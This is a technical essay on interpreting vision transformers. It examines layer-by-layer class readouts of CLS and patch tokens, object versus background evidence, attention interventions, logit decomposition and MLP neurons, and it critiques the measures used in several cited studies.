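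The CLS readouts are consistent with this. On strongly blurred or noisy images, all the models gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers, but the copies trained on the strongest corruption gave it a higher probability in the middle to late layers. On average, these copies also first predicted the correct class at an earlier layer than the original model did, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. The accuracy gains didn't carry over between blur and noise, so the changes in the later layers seem fairly specific to the type of corruption.

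The averages for the first correct layer include only images that the model classifies correctly at some layer, because the others have no first correct layer. This is reasonable, but each model's average then covers a different set of images, which can hide a real difference between models or create a false one.

Suppose the original model gets 70 out of 100 images right at some layer, and the first correct layer is 9 on average. Fine-tuning moves all 70 half a layer earlier, to an average of 8.5, and the model also gets 10 harder images right for the first time at layer 12. The new average is (70 × 8.5 + 10 × 12) / 80 ≈ 8.9, which hides most of the improvement. Now suppose instead that fine-tuning moves no image earlier, but the model no longer gets 10 of the original 70 right at any layer, and those 10 used to become correct at layer 12. The average falls from 9 to 8.5, which looks like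 an improvement even though the model only gets fewer images right.

Accuracy on the damaged images went up in the fine-tuning study, so the first case seems closer to what happened. If the newly correct images tend to become correct late, the published averages understate how much earlier the class appears. There are two easy ways to avoid having to guess:

- Average only over images that both models classify correctly at some layer. This compares like with like but leaves out the hardest images.
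- For each layer, plot the share of all images whose correct class has ranked first at that layer or before. Images that never become correct stay in the denominator, so nothing drops out.

Fine-tuning usually updates the class head and the final normalisation along with the blocks. The correct class could then rank first at an earlier layer because the new head suits the middle layers' CLS tokens better, even if those tokens have hardly changed. Applying the original normalisation and head to the fine-tuned model's tokens, and the new ones to the original model's tokens, would help to separate the effect of the new head and normalisation from the effect of changes in the tokens.

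### First correct and finally settled

The first correct layer may also be one where the correct class ranks first only briefly. If the correct class, "zebra", ranks first after block 4, third after block 5, and first again from block 10 onward, the first correct layer is still 4.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter measure, the saturation layer, after which the top-ranked class never changes. In the zebra example, this is layer 10. Because the saturation layer is defined by the model's own final prediction, it needs no labels and applies equally to wrong predictions. Researchers studying a mistake can use it to find the layer from which the wrong class stayed first, then check whether the correct class had ranked first before that.

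They applied the class head to the CLS token of a 24-block ViT-L/16 for 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They computed a saturation layer for each of the top five places in the final ranking and found that the first place tends to settle before the second, the second before the third, and so on. This tendency is weak for individual images, but far too consistent to be chance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average agreement with this order was 0.149, with ties counted as disagreement, and 59% of images scored above zero.

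The researchers interpret this as a series of separate tasks, in which the network fixes one place in the ranking and then the next. At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. If the top class usually leads the second by more than the second leads the third, small later updates will change the lower places more often. The researchers also found a weaker version of the same order in an untrained GPT-2, so the order doesn't depend entirely on training.

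This study also has a selection effect. It keeps only images whose top class settles within the first 85% of the layers, which for ViT-L/16 means by block 20. This leaves enough later blocks for the lower ranks to settle, but it excludes the images whose top class settles last. An average saturation layer computed from the remaining images would therefore be too early.

### Do broad categories come first?

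If the correct class is near the top of the ranking long before it ranks first, identifiability does not show which classes are still above it, because many different rankings have the same average. They may be similar classes, in which case the network recognises a dog before it recognises a border collie. An identifiability of 0.95 is consistent with this, since a readout that recognises dogs but not their breeds scores 0.94.

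Joseph gives the example of a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. Just before block 9, the readout classified the cat as a dog, and one block later as a cat. Joseph interprets this as the network having detected "animal" first. In a readout, "animal" can only appear as high scores for several animals, or as the wrong animal in first place. But the example is a single image from a series of patch-by-patch readouts, so it is weak evidence about CLS tokens in general.

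The best evidence that an image's broad attributes emerge before its exact class comes from convolutional networks, which build up their features from small local filters. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) examined how such networks represent 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes, and the thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents the work in more detail. For each image, the method finds the 30 images with the most similar activations at a given layer and checks what they depict. As depth increases, these neighbours first share the image's broad attributes and only later its exact class. The study measures distances between images without using a class head, and vision transformers may not behave the same way.

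There is less evidence for vision transformers, and some of it suggests the opposite. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) examines the CLS token in all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each token from a few features out of a large set, 12,288 in this case. The researchers checked which ImageNet classes activated each feature and whether those classes formed a natural group in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

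In the early layers, the CLS token was not useful for classification. At layer 24, most autoencoder features responded either to a single class or to several unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features each matched a complete group, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Features that cleanly matched broad groups therefore became more common in the later layers, after single-class features had appeared. One sentence in the paper's discussion contradicts these results by describing early layers as the better match to the class hierarchy. The findings depend on which features the autoencoder happened to learn, and DINOv2 trains without labels, so a supervised classifier could still identify the broad group before the exact class.

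*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) found another exception in LLaVA and InternVL, two language models that accept images. In both, the correct scene label's score in the image tokens predicted whether the model would classify the scene correctly as early as the first layer, at 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.63 for InternVL, where 0.5 is chance. For a broader category in InternVL, this measure started near chance and climbed to 0.85 around layers 25 to 28, so the more specific label became predictive first. However, how well a label's score predicts the model's accuracy isn't quite the same as how readable the label is. In models of this type, a vision network has also usually processed the image before the language model's first layer, so an early broad-to-exact stage could already be over.

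Two other results address related questions but are not evidence on this one. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) trained a ViT to predict a bird's order, family and species at three different depths, and layers 8, 10 and 12 worked better than 6, 9 and 12 or 10, 11 and 12. All three arrangements put the order first and the species last, so the experiment shows how to space the levels but doesn't test whether a network would learn this sequence without being trained to. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) found that neurons for objects and organisms are rare in a ViT's early layers and dominate the late ones. This shows a progression from simple to complex features, but "dog" and "border collie" would both count as complex, so it doesn't show whether the network recognizes one before the other.

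None of these studies applied a ViT classifier's own class head to its CLS token and compared broad with exact predictions. The most direct way to do this would be fairly easy: count how often the top-ranked class at each block belongs to the right broad group. But a broad group is easier to hit by chance. For a photo of a dog, a randomly chosen ImageNet class is some dog breed about 12% of the time and the right breed 0.1% of the time.

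Splitting identifiability into two curves removes this problem. The first shows how often the true class scores higher than a random class outside its group, and the second how often it scores higher than a random class in the same group. Both start at about 50%. For the imaginary readout that recognises dogs but not breeds, the first is 100% and the second 50%.

Even then, the curve for outside rivals could rise earlier simply because the final lead over them is larger, with both kinds of evidence growing at the same rate. Suppose that in the final output "border collie" leads non-dogs by 10 points on average and other breeds by 4. At a block where only 30% of each average lead has built up, the leads average 3 and 1.2. If they vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 3, "border collie" beats about 84% of non-dogs but only 66% of other breeds.

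Comparing the average leads themselves avoids this. With $G$ as the group that contains the true class $y$, the two leads after block $b$ are

$$M_{\text{out}}(b) = \text{logit}_y - \operatorname*{mean}_{c \notin G} \text{logit}_c \qquad M_{\text{in}}(b) = \text{logit}_y - \operatorname*{mean}_{c \in G,\, c \neq y} \text{logit}_c$$

averaged over all images. Dividing each by its own value after the last block puts them on the same scale, from about 0 to 1. In the border collie example both would stand at 0.3. If the curve for $M_{\text{out}}$ were clearly higher than the one for $M_{\text{in}}$ in the middle blocks, the class head would be picking up the broad category first.

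## Reading the patch tokens and comparing them with the CLS token

A model that classifies from the CLS token does not normally apply its class head to the patch tokens, but the head still ranks the correct class first for most of them. Vilas and colleagues tested this by applying the head to every patch token after the last block. In ViT-B/32, it ranked the correct class first for 60.73% of patch tokens, or about 30 of the 49 in an average image, compared with 0.1% for a random ranking.

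| Model | Patches with the correct class first | Images with at least one such patch | Accuracy | Misclassified images with at least one such patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% | 76% or more |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% | 82% or more |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% | 79% or more |
| ViT-B/16, MIIL (cleaner pretraining labels) | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% | 67% or more |
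| Variant with a refinement module | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% | 75% or more |
| ViT-B/16 with average pooling | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% | 91% or more |

The last column applies the earlier calculation for ViT-B/32 to all six models and gives the minimum for each.

The patch rate reflects more than the classifier's accuracy. The MIIL model is only about half a point more accurate than the ordinary ViT-B/16, but its patch rate is more than 11 points higher.

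A seventh model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, reached 90.35%, but this rate is not comparable with the others. It has 100 classes, so chance is 1%, and CIFAR-100 has no large group of similar classes like ImageNet's 120 dog breeds. CIFAR-100 images are also only 32 pixels wide, and the object usually fills most of the frame, so there is less background to misclassify.

The average-pooling model has a low rate even though it is the only one of these models whose training sends every final patch token through the class head, because the loss depends only on the average. Suppose "zebra" leads its closest rival by 10 points on 25 patches and trails it by 2 points on the other 24. The average lead is (250 − 48) / 49 ≈ 4.1 points, so the model is right although nearly half of its patches are wrong. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses the same property to draw heat maps of where the evidence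 for a class lies, by applying the class weights to each patch token of such a model. The average-pooling model also has the largest share of images with at least one correct patch, which suggests that its patches differ more from one another than those of the other models.

### Correct patches in misclassified images

In all six models, most misclassified images still have a patch that ranks the correct class first. This does not by itself show that the patches contained the right answer and the network failed to transfer it to the CLS token.

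Accuracy figures from another study make this doubtful. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) tested a ViT-B/16 that ranked the correct class first for 84.20% of the ImageNet validation images and in the top five for 97.16%. So when this model was wrong, its final CLS token still ranked the correct class second to fifth about 82% of the time, the same as the minimum for the patches of ViT-B/16 in the table. The two studies used different weights and images, so the match is partly luck. Even so, the correct class seems to be near the top in the CLS token about as often as it comes first in some patch.

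One control would use correctly classified images. For each one, one would take the class that the CLS token ranks second and check whether any patch ranks it first. If this happens nearly as often as some patch ranks the correct class first in misclassified images, the patches just reflect the model's leading candidates, whether or not they are correct.

Also, some answers counted as errors are reasonable, because an ImageNet photograph has one label but may contain several objects from the 1,000 classes. If a picture of a desk has the label "mouse" and the model answers "keyboard", a patch on the mouse may well rank "mouse" first. The patch readout is then correct and informative, but the model hasn't really lost the information, since it chose another object in the picture. Checking whether the correct patches lie on the labelled object would help to identify these cases.

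### Object patches and background patches

Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines in ImageNet-S to score object patches and background patches separately. In ViT-B/32, object patches became identifiable in earlier blocks than background patches and reached higher scores, but background patches also scored high in the late blocks. After the last block, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of object patches and 56.24% of background patches.

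These two rates average to the overall 60.73% if about 29% of the patches (14 of 49) are on the object. In that case, about two thirds of the correct patches are on the background, because the background has many more patches.

Schaffer and colleagues found what looks like the opposite trend with depth in a ViT-B/16. Object and background patches had similar logits for the true class in early layers, but object patches had higher logits in later layers. The two results are compatible because class identifiability can't go above 1. Once the true class ranks near the top in every patch, its logit can keep rising faster in object patches with little effect on identifiability.

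Vilas and colleagues offer two explanations for correct class predictions from background patches. The patches may receive class information from the object through attention. Alternatively, the class weights may include typical surroundings, so that a patch of snow counts as evidence for "dogsled" even when the image contains no dogs or sled. They ran two kinds of intervention on ViT-B/32 that are relevant to these explanations.

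### Cutting attention between patches

In one experiment, Vilas and colleagues set the attention weights from each patch to every other patch to zero. The share of patches for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance. They conclude that patches can't develop a class-specific representation in isolation.

Removing the attention between the patches and the CLS token instead didn't change the rate, so the patches don't get their class information from the CLS token. This fits with the fact that models without a CLS token classify about as well as models with one. It also fits a test in which Ghiasi and colleagues kept the CLS token away from the patches until the last block, and the model still classified most images correctly.

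The drop to 0.12% is harder to interpret because the intervention might also damage the network more generally. The weights that a patch gives to the 50 tokens of ViT-B/32 normally add up to 1. If a patch gives every token an equal weight of 0.02 and the intervention removes the 48 other patches, the remaining weights add up to only 0.04. The patch then receives a far smaller update than it ever did in training. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would distort the update in another way, because the patch would receive its own value at 25 times the usual strength. In both cases, the tokens become less and less like those the later layers were trained on as they pass through the 12 blocks.

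The size of the drop is a reason to suspect general damage. A square of 32 × 32 pixels can be enough to recognise a zebra's stripes or a leopard's coat, so a network that still worked normally on isolated squares should score clearly above 0.1%.

Dropping the CLS token doesn't rule this out. It shows that setting attention weights to zero isn't harmful in itself, but it removes only one of each patch's 50 weights, while dropping the other patches removes 48.

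It is also unclear whether the patches could still attend to the CLS token in the main experiment. If they could, some information could have travelled from patch to patch through that token. The paper mentions only the weights between patches. But the option in the code is named `self_only`, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, which suggests that each patch could attend only to itself.

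Networks can learn to classify images with much less long-range attention if they are trained that way. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) trained a small ViT in which every layer used attention within small windows (window size 4) instead of across the whole image. Its accuracy was 63.9%, compared with 72.3% with ordinary attention. Patches in a window can still exchange information, so this doesn't test complete isolation. A network trained with full attention hasn't had to learn to work with so little long-range attention.

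The experiment by Vilas and colleagues therefore shows that this trained ViT-B/32 needs attention between patches to produce readable classes. It doesn't show that a single square contains too little information. Several variations would help to separate the two:

- Cut the attention in one block at a time. General damage should be much smaller, and the results would show at which depth the exchange between patches matters.
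- Replace each patch's attention update with the average update at that place over many images. This removes the information about the particular image but keeps the update at a typical size.
- Check the CLS token's own prediction, since it can still attend to every patch. If it is often correct, the patches still contain class information, but in a form that the class head can't read directly.

### Removing the object or the background

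In the other experiment, Vilas and colleagues deleted either the object patches or the background patches from the input, after adding the position embeddings, and read out the patches that were left:

| Patches read | All patches present | Other kind removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background patches | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Object patches and background patches both predict the class less accurately when the model doesn't receive the other kind. But without the object patches, the correct class still ranks first for more than a third of the background patches, which is almost 400 times the chance level. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the class weights contain information about the typical surroundings of objects.

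Removing the background causes a larger drop than removing the object (27 points against 18), but it also deletes more patches (about 35 of the 49, against about 14). The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that the background matters more than the object. Deleting the same number of patches at random would show how much of each drop comes from the shorter input alone.

Ghiasi and colleagues ran a similar test on the final prediction, using the rectangular bounding boxes available for some ImageNet training images. With everything outside the box masked, a ViT-B/32 kept about 92% of its full-image accuracy. This loss is much smaller than the one Vilas and colleagues measured in the object patches, whose rate fell by 38% without the background. A possible explanation is that the object patches still contain enough information for the CLS token to classify the image, but their own readouts depend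 more on the missing patches. If so, the drop in a patch readout would overstate how much class information the model has lost.

The results for background alone differ even more. With the box masked, the accuracy of Ghiasi and colleagues' ViT-B/32 fell to about 15% of its full-image value, whereas the background patches of Vilas and colleagues kept 69% of their original rate. (For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the figure was about 9%, so the ViT does make more use of the background.)

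The most likely reason is that some background patches contain parts of the object. An object's outline doesn't follow the patch grid, so patches along its edge usually show both object and background. In a 7 × 7 grid, an object that fills a block of 4 × 4 patches has up to 20 patches directly around it, more than half of the rest of the image. A bounding box is also larger than the object's outline, so masking the box removes more of these edges. If this explanation is right, the 38.68% includes many patches that show part of a leg or tail. Leaving out all patches that touch the outline would give a better estimate of how much the surroundings contribute.

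Other differences could also contribute. Ghiasi and colleagues masked pixels instead of deleting tokens, and scored the CLS token instead of the patches. A large blank rectangle may disrupt the model's predictions more than missing tokens do.

### Whether all patches end up with the same information

If background patches rank the correct class first so often, the network may simply be giving every patch the same information by the end. Ghiasi and colleagues argue that it does. They applied the class head of a ViT-B/16 to one patch position at a time in the last layer, without any fine-tuning, and measured accuracy on the ImageNet validation set:

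| Token given to the class head | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token | 84.20% | 97.16% |
| Patch token, average over positions | 75.75% | 90.99% |
| Patch token, best position | 80.16% | 95.65% |

They conclude that the last layer works like average pooling and leaves all tokens with roughly the same information. They argue that this layer has to collect information from the whole image for the CLS token and, because it processes the patch tokens with the same weights, does much the same for them.

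They also tested individual features, meaning single entries of the vectors inside the MLP layers. For each feature, they took the images that activated it most, blacked out a growing share of the patches where it was active, and counted how many patches stayed active. In every layer except the last, the number fell in proportion, as one would expect if each patch's activation depends mainly on its own part of the image.

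Joseph's result for the photograph of the cat sitting in a toilet seems incompatible with this. The final-layer readout ranked "cat" classes first for the patches on the cat and "toilet" first for those on the toilet. Joseph calls this emergent segmentation because the network was not trained to divide images into objects.

Ghiasi and colleagues' accuracy figures don't rule out such a map, because they show only that patches at different positions are right about equally often, not that patches in the same image agree. In Vilas and colleagues' ViT-B/16, 97.45% of images had at least one correct patch, but only 67.04% of all patches were correct. The two figures would be equal if all the patches in each image had the same top class. Instead, in images with at least one correct patch, an average of 31% of the patches rank an incorrect class first.

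The residual stream suggests how both observations could be true of one network. Suppose attention in the last block really does work like average pooling, so that every patch receives nearly the same update $\bar{a}$. Then

$$x_i^{12} \approx x_i^{11} + \bar{a} + m_i^{12}$$

The shared update is added to each patch's token from block 11, which can still contain information about that patch's part of the image. If the normalisation's $\sigma$ is held fixed, each patch's logits are then roughly the sum of a shared part and a local part.

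Suppose the shared part gives "cat" 10 points, "toilet" 9.5 and every other class 5 or less, and the local part adds 1 point for whatever the patch depicts. Patches on the cat score 11 for "cat" and 9.5 for "toilet", while patches on the toilet score 10 for "cat" and 10.5 for "toilet". The map separates the two objects perfectly, although the patches share most of every logit. In a photograph of a cat on a lawn, the shared part might put "cat" 5 points ahead of every other class. Every patch would then rank "cat" first, even with an extra point for something in the background.

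Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, so accuracy on them is a poor test of whether patches keep local information. The photograph of a cat in a toilet is a much better test, but it is only one image. Another of Joseph's maps supports the idea that patch predictions are partly local. In it, the readout labelled the centre of a green apple as a bagel, which makes sense for a round shape seen in isolation and is unlikely to have come from a summary of the whole image.

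Schaffer and colleagues' comparison of the last two blocks covers far more images. In ViT-B/32, the true class scored higher on object patches than on background patches in 97.5% of images before the last block and 94.5% after it, a slightly smaller drop than in ViT-B/16. In these two models, the last block seems to blur the differences between parts of the image without removing them, but this measure doesn't capture how large the local part is.

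One could measure this directly by taking images with two labelled objects and subtracting one class's logit from the other's at each patch. The average difference over all patches is the shared part, and each patch's deviation from that average is the local part. If Ghiasi and colleagues are right about the last layer, the deviations should be smaller relative to the average at block 12 than at block 11.

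### Patch tokens as input to the class head

The patch rates in all of these experiments are lower than the accuracy of the CLS token. This could mean that patch tokens contain less class information, or that the class head is less suited to reading them.

To trace the separation between CLS and patch tokens mentioned earlier, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between the two before and after each layer of a DINOv2 ViT-L, averaged over all blocks and 1,000 images. Attention made them more similar, while the layer normalisation just before attention reduced their similarity to about zero. In the standard DINOv2 and in DeiT-III, a supervised classifier, the similarity became negative. The patches remained similar to one another throughout.

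A single normalisation layer can make CLS and patch tokens less similar, even though it applies the same operation to both, because it has a separate learned scale for each coordinate. For example, a CLS token (10, 3, 0) and a patch token (10, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.92 because of their large first coordinate. If the layer multiplies this coordinate by 0.1, and we ignore the other steps of the normalisation, the tokens become (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and their similarity falls to 0.1. Marouani and colleagues found that CLS and patch tokens have their largest values in partly different coordinates, and that fewer of these coordinates are shared in deeper blocks. Near the end of the network, one coordinate was large in the patches and almost zero in the CLS token.

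Such a coordinate could distort a readout. If it is close to zero in every CLS token, its class weights hardly affect the loss, so training does little to constrain them. When a patch token has a large value there, the readout multiplies that value by these poorly constrained weights and favours some classes arbitrarily. The large value also raises the token's standard deviation $\sigma$, so the final normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates.

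If the coordinate has a similar value in all patches, this bias affects class rankings but not maps, like the shared term in the DINOv2 heads. Top-1 rates for patches would then be too low, even where a map of the true class's logit looks fine.

Marouani and colleagues studied the normalisation before attention, not the final one, and mostly in self-supervised models, so it's unclear how much this matters for the classifiers of Vilas and colleagues. Over 60% of patches predict the correct class in an ordinary ViT-B/32, so the mismatch can't be severe there. The mismatch is easy to check in any model by comparing the average size of each coordinate in the final CLS tokens and in the patch tokens, then looking at the class weights for the coordinates that differ most.

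### Background patches that resemble the CLS token

Shi and colleagues compared the patch tokens with the CLS token without using the class head. They found the final patch token with the highest cosine similarity to the CLS token and checked whether its patch was inside the object's bounding box. It was in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 68.4% for a ResNet, where the average of all positions replaced the CLS token. A random patch would be inside the box with probability equal to the box's share of the image area, so the ViT's result could be close to chance if the boxes cover around 40% of the image.

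Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input images of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with those most similar to the CLS token, didn't reduce accuracy and in some cases raised it slightly. Masking 70% of the patches, starting with the least similar, reduced accuracy by up to 60%. They conclude that the network spreads information from the object into background patches and uses those patches to represent the whole image, a behavior they call lazy aggregation.

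This does not necessarily contradict Schaffer and colleagues, who found higher true-class logits on the object in almost all images for most ViT-B/16 models. A patch can be very similar to the CLS token for reasons that have little to do with the class. In a simplified example, tokens have just two coordinates, one for general properties of the image and one for the true class. If the CLS token is (10, 3), a background patch of (10, 1) has a similarity of 0.98 to it and an object patch of (4, 4) only 0.88, although the object patch has much more evidence for the class.

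The similarity scores alone therefore don't prove that background patches carry class information. The class head ranks the correct class first for 56.24% of background patches, which is better evidence.

The masking test adds that the model doesn't need the pixels under the most similar patches. If those patches do contain class information, at least part of it probably came from the object. Two further experiments support this, though both changes also made the classifier worse:

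| Change in training | Most similar patch inside the box | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, window attention in every layer | rose from 50.1% to 59.8% | fell from 72.3% to 63.9% |
| ViT-Base, larger patches (28 pixels instead of 16) | rose from 44% to 52% | fell from 62% to 55% |

Window attention makes it harder for information to spread from the object to distant patches, and larger patches leave fewer background patches for it to spread to. Adding register tokens, by contrast, didn't help (41.5% instead of 42.7%). An earlier theory held that ViTs without registers use some patches to store global information, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* that some of the claims behind it don't hold for every model.

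Background patches probably get their class evidence from both the object and its surroundings. The existing experiments can't determine how much comes from each, because the surroundings in ordinary photographs are usually typical for the object. Pasting objects onto unrelated backgrounds would remove this problem. If a zebra is pasted into a kitchen and "zebra" is the top prediction at patches far from it, the evidence must have reached those patches through attention, since nothing about a kitchen suggests a zebra.

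## Separating what attention and MLP layers add

Information from elsewhere in the image can reach a patch only through attention, but the MLP layers may still do much to turn that information into a class. A readout after each block can't separate the two layers' contributions, because by then the token contains both updates. Splitting the final logit into one term per update works better than adding a readout between the two layers, because the difference between two readouts is a poor measure of what a layer added.

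### One term for each update

The final CLS token is its starting value plus 24 updates, and its logit for class $c$ is $v_c \cdot x / \sigma(x) + k_c$, as derived earlier. Putting the sum in place of $x$ gives

$$\text{logit}_c = k_c + \frac{v_c \cdot x^0}{\sigma} + \sum_{b=1}^{12} \frac{v_c \cdot a^b}{\sigma} + \sum_{b=1}^{12} \frac{v_c \cdot m^b}{\sigma}$$

All the vectors here belong to the CLS token, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its final state. Since $\sigma$ is fixed for a given image, the 26 terms add up exactly to the logit, which makes a good check on the code. Researchers who study language models call this decomposition direct logit attribution.

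$k_c$ and $x^0$ are the same for every image, so any difference between images must come from the updates, apart from a small effect of $\sigma$ on the second term.

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the output of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, in this way. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names, which serve as class weights. The paper takes the mean and standard deviation from the forward pass, as above, but spreads the mean and the learned shift equally over the attention terms. The formula above instead subtracts each update's own mean from that update. The total is the same, but individual terms can differ.

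The attention terms split further. Leaving out constants, the attention update of the CLS token in block $b$ is

$$a^b = \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \alpha_i^{b,h}\, W^{b,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{b-1})$$

where $\alpha_i^{b,h}$ is the attention weight that the CLS token gives to token $i$ in head $h$, and $W^{b,h}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. Each head therefore has its own term, and so does each token within a head. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses the same sum to examine the 384 heads of a CLIP ViT-L/14 one by one.

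As with readouts, a single class's term is more informative after one subtracts the average over all classes. One can also compare two classes directly. In Joseph's demonstration of the method on a ViT classifier, the logits for tabby cat and collie begin to separate from the banana logit at the eighth layer. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) also uses differences, giving a component a positive score if its update favours a convex completion of a shape and a negative score if it favours a concave one.

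### Why a readout can stay flat while a layer contributes half

Suppose only three updates contribute to the logit for the class "zebra", two from attention layers and then one from an MLP layer. Their dot products with $v_c$ are 3, 3 and 6, the final $\sigma$ is 2, and the constant and the starting token contribute nothing. The logit is (3 + 3 + 6) / 2 = 6, of which the MLP layer contributes 6 / 2 = 3.

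Just before the MLP layer, the dot products add up to 6. If the token's standard deviation at that point is 1, the readout is also 6. A plot of the logit against depth would then be flat across the MLP layer, suggesting that the layer did nothing.

The change in a readout across a layer has two parts:

$$\frac{v_c \cdot (x + m)}{\sigma_{\text{after}}} - \frac{v_c \cdot x}{\sigma_{\text{before}}} = \frac{v_c \cdot m}{\sigma_{\text{after}}} - v_c \cdot x \left(\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{before}}} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

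In the example, the update adds 6/2 = 3 points, and the larger standard deviation takes 6 × (1 − 1/2) = 3 points from what was already there. The readout can also fall when the layer removes no evidence for the zebra. An update at right angles to $v_c$ that doubles $\sigma$ halves the readout (apart from $k_c$).

In real networks, updates do grow with depth. In *Revisiting Vision Transformer from the View of Path Ensemble*, Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the size of each block's total update in a small ViT with 12 blocks. It rose clearly with depth and peaked in block 11. Rank-based scores such as class identifiability mostly avoid the problem, because $\sigma$ is the same for all classes.

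Readouts and decompositions therefore provide different information. In language models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a readout shows where the answer becomes visible, while direct attribution shows which components produce it.

### Comparing each update with the stream

Vilas and colleagues compared attention and MLP layers using five measures of their own rather than this decomposition. The measures cover the patch tokens as well as the CLS token.

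The class similarity change rate should show how often a layer raises the logit of the correct class. Attention layers scored above chance in at least some blocks of every model. Their rates were generally higher for the CLS token, which receives information about the image only through attention. In the early and middle blocks, their rates were also significantly higher for patches on the object than for background patches. The rates for MLP layers peaked around the second-to-last block, except in the average-pooling model, but were otherwise below chance.

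Taken literally, this means that most MLP layers lower the correct class's logit in most tokens. That is possible, because attention could make up for it, but the definition suggests another explanation. Vilas and colleagues compare $E \cdot O(X)$, where $O(X)$ is the layer's output, with $E \cdot X$, where $X$ is its input. In their appendix, a layer's output is the update alone, before the addition to the stream. If the code follows these equations, the measure compares the update's own logit with the logit of everything the token contained before:

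| Logit of the input | Logit of the update | Logit after the layer | Real change | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 | rises | no increase |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | rises | increase |
| −5 | −2 | −7 | falls | increase |

Their description in words, that the correct class's logit should "increase", better fits a comparison of the stream before and after the layer. Anyone can settle the question by checking whether the released code adds the input back before projecting the output. The separate rate Vilas and colleagues computed for whole blocks should not have this problem, because a block's output includes its input.

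If the measure does use the update alone, the MLP peak is more impressive, because when the correct class already has a positive logit, an update counts only if it more than doubles that logit. The below-chance rates, however, mean very little, since a layer could help every token slightly and still score zero. The measure would also be easier to satisfy in early blocks, where the correct class has a low logit, so attention could seem to start helping earlier than it does.

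The next measure looks at top classes. For each token, Vilas and colleagues checked whether the stream's top class after a block matched the top class of the attention update, of the MLP update or of the stream before them. In early blocks it mostly matched none of these. This can easily happen when several vectors add up:

| | Fox | Cat | Dog | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the block | **3** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
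| Attention update | 0 | **3** | 0 | 2 |
| MLP update | 0 | 0 | **3** | 2 |
| Stream after the block | 3 | 3 | 3 | **6** |

The stream's top class matched the top class of the layers' updates more often in later blocks. The match rate peaked in the last block for attention layers and in block 11 for MLP layers (in ViT-L/16, the MLP peak was closer to the last block). Some increase is expected whatever the layers do, because the updates and the stream increasingly agree on the class. If they all rank "zebra" first, a match does not show that the layer put "zebra" in the stream. The MLP peak is more informative, because agreement alone would not make the match rate fall in the last block.

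### MLP layers as key-value memories

The other three measures depend on a way of looking at an MLP layer that also comes from research on language models. The MLP in ViT-B has 3,072 neurons, each with two learned vectors of 768 numbers, a key and a value. (They are unrelated to the keys and values inside an attention layer.) For token $i$, the layer computes

$$p_{ij} = \mathrm{GELU}\!\left(\text{key}_j \cdot \mathrm{LN}(u_i) + \text{const}_j\right), \qquad m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{3072} p_{ij}\, \text{value}_j + \text{bias}$$

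The key determines how strongly the neuron responds to the token. GELU, the nonlinearity, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The layer then multiplies the value vector by the resulting coefficient $p_{ij}$ and adds the product to the token.

A value vector has the same length as a token and is a fixed part of the model, so one can apply the class weights to it directly, without an image. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, the value vector of neuron 4 scores highest for racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. Suppose its dot product is 0.8 with the weights for "tennis ball" and 0.1 with those for "goldfish". If a token matches the key with a coefficient of 2, the neuron adds 1.6 to the token's dot product for "tennis ball" and 0.2 to the one for "goldfish". The key might respond to a net, a court or a round object, but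 Vilas and colleagues left interpreting the keys for future work.

Some other neurons in the same block favour similarly clear groups:

| Model and neuron | Highest-scoring classes |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, neuron 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
| ViT-B/32, neuron 35 | rifle, revolver, assault rifle, scabbard, holster |
| ViT-B/16, neuron 2 | boathouse, paddle, water buffalo, gondola |
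| ViT-B/16, neuron 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

The classes in a group aren't always the same kind of object. One group includes both spiders and spider webs, and the classes of neuron 2 have water in common. A neuron like this could help explain why a patch of background counts as evidence for an object that usually appears in front of it.

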